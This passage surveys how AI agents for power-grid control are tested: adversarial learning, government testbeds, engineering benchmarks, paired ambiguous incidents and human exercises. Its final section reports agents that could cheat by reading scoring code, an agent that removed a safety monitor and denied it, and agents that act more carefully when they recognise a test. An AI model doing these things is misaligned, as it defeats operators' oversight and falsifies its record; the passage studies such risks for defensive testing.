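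Later research has concentrated on the control problem. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) survey the competitions and the work that followed, and compare actions, observations, rewards and simple switching rules in their own experiments. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) is closer to what a regulator would need. It proposes numerical measures of how well a trained agent for relieving overloaded lines copes with disturbances. The measures are intended for checking finished systems under the EU's AI Act. The paper argues that earlier work lacked formal definitions of robustness and resilience.

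### An opponent that learns

In the 2020 and 2021 competitions, the opponent followed a fixed procedure and disconnected only one line at a time. Eric Veith of the University of Oldenburg and his colleagues use an opponent that learns. Their approach, adversarial resilience learning, began partly as a testing method. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) proposed pitting an attacking agent against a defending one as a repeatable test that might reveal weaknesses nobody had thought to list.

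Their first results came from a preliminary version in simulated power systems. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, Veith's group has since developed an AI that can operate power grids and deal effectively with unexpected problems, though the university is describing its own work.

A learning opponent can search only within its simulator, and it may win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator instead of a weakness in the grid. Engineers have to examine each success to see which it exploited. The defender may also become good at beating only one opponent, so the final test should use one it hasn't faced. Because the defender's task is to protect the grid's performance, a high score wouldn't show that it can tell an attack from a fault.

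US agencies opened two testbeds in 2026. In April, CESER (2026), the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, launched Mjölnir with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Companies can upload AI models that support grid operations and measure how likely the models are to behave unsafely or expose confidential data under attack, and how they perform when something fails.

In July, CESER (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, which is for testing language models and agents. Testers can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect, or they can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The second method suits ambiguous anomalies well. Testers could remove readings one at a time and note when the agent's advice becomes wrong, and whether it had answered "unknown" before then. CESER's announcement gives no results for any model.

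### Tests of engineering skill

Language-model agents already do well on short engineering problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) contains 41 types of task, such as calculating short-circuit currents, identifying bad data in a state estimate and locating a damaged section of line. A program scores each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the agent's written explanation, so an agent gets no credit for a fluent argument for an unsafe setting.

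Trashchenkov ran three agents in June 2026. The two strongest, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Cursor's Composer 2.5, averaged 97.3% on the public tasks and at least 99.5% on new tasks generated from a private seed, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents. But each task involves a network of only a few buses and supplies all the necessary data. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent knows the methods, but not how it would act when two meters give conflicting readings and it can't reach anyone by phone.

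Cheaper models made serious mistakes, including a short-circuit current a thousand times too small. Results also depended on the software around the model. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 78% when it worked through a program called OpenCode but only 44% through another called Aider. Each combination ran only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a gap this large means that a test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. If a supplier replaces the model, the company should test the agent in the simulator again.

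The most instructive result was a scoring error in the benchmark. All three agents correctly identified the faulted section of line, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it mispredicted which fault indicators would register the current. Its self-check missed the error because the reference solution used the same code. Trashchenkov recommends treating a failure that every agent shares as a possible error in the test, and then checking, since the agents sometimes do share a blind spot. The official answer is even more likely to be wrong in tests of ambiguous incidents, so an engineer who didn't write the case should review it.

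Some tests also examine how the agent reached its answer. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) asks agents to find the most dangerous pairs of equipment failures on a 39-bus grid, using a limited number of simulations to check their ideas. A hidden program recalculates the results and scores the report. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pair, wasted simulations on duplicates, backed up their claims and submitted an answer. When the cause of an incident is in doubt, investigators may find a reliable trail of evidence as valuable as the answer.

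### Same early readings, different causes

The most direct way to test behaviour under ambiguity is to give the agent two incidents that look identical at first but have different causes. No set of such pairs seems to have been published for grid-control agents. The closest work is the small study by Ahsan and colleagues, in which slightly unusual inputs suggested a fault and only the program's later values revealed tampering.

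Control rooms lost communications links both in the Polish attacks and while Spain was restoring power, and investigators found no sign of an attacker in the Spanish case. A tester could use these incidents to write two scenarios in which the agent sees the same lost link for the first ten minutes. Then, in one scenario, the telecom company reports a damaged cable, and in the other, unrelated sites across the country report the same trouble.

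During the first ten minutes, the agent should act the same way in both versions of the test, and its actions should be acceptable whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Once the evidence differs, its estimates of the cause should diverge, and testers can measure how long that takes.

If the agent behaves differently before the evidence does, it has found a clue that a control room wouldn't offer, such as a revealing file name or a pattern peculiar to the simulator. Language models usually give varying answers to the same input, so a single run of each version can't establish this. Suppose the agent calls the operator in 13 of 20 runs of one version and 11 of 20 of the other. Chance easily explains the difference. If the counts were 18 and 5, testers should look for a leak before trusting any of the scores. (These counts are illustrative.)

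Some test cases should leave the cause undetermined. Investigators still have two explanations for the second transformer trip at North Hyde, and an agent that has only practised on cases with a known cause may learn that there is always an answer. In an undetermined case, the correct answer is "unknown", and the agent is wrong to name a cause confidently, even if it is one of the possible ones.

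### Exercises with people

Unlike software tests, exercises can show whether an operator reads the agent's message or whether the security desk picks up the phone. The best-known exercise in North America is GridEx, which NERC's E-ISAC holds every two years. Companies use their own plans and staff to practise responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid.

An exercise like this would be a good way to see an agent hand over to manual control, or to find out that its warnings go to a mailbox nobody monitors. It can't produce an error rate, because each company goes through the scenario only once.

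Participants also know that an attack is coming. In the 2020 DARPA exercise described earlier, staff ruled out 18 attack techniques before they settled on an ordinary fault. An agent whose instructions mention an exercise could be similarly biased towards suspecting an attack. Organisers can reduce this bias by including ordinary equipment failures, not announcing which events are malicious, and leaving some hours in which nothing happens. Quiet hours also let them check whether the agent raises false alarms.

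### Whether good conduct in a test continues in service

Trashchenkov notes that an agent with free access to a computer's files could cheat on a test by finding the scoring program and grading its own answers, and that a written instruction not to do so is no safeguard. The benchmark therefore removes the answers and the scoring code before the agent starts. This isolation would not stop a determined search of the whole machine, so Trashchenkov recommends stronger barriers for serious competitions. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. This is a reason to take the risk of cheating seriously on a grid, where removing a monitor could do more harm than distorting a test score.

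An agent might recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in service. OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule for apparent simulations, described earlier, but an agent may not follow it. A company can check for a difference by comparing the agent's behaviour in the simulator with its behaviour in the silent trial in production. If the agent asks for a second reading in 90% of simulated conflicts between meters but only 60% of live ones (illustrative figures), the company should find out why. The live conflicts may be easier, so the company should compare similar cases.

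An agent's behavior on other kinds of work only partly predicts how it will behave on a grid. If a general-purpose model cheats on coding tasks, a grid company has good reason to look for similar shortcuts, such as reporting a study that the agent never ran. But the company can't assume the agent will cheat at the same rate, because that depends on the tools, the instructions and how closely someone is checking. In a test much closer to a control room, Xia (*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, 2026) found that Claude models usually cross-checked the data on a simulated local grid without being told to, but misleading inputs still led them to approve some unsafe actions.

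Testers should record how often the agent skips a check that it normally makes, and separate software should enforce any check that matters. Testers will need many runs to be confident that violations are rare. If the agent breaks no rule in 300 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles 5,000 anomalies a year would commit 50 violations. That is tolerable if the worst of them is a skipped second reading, but not if any of them can open a transmission line.
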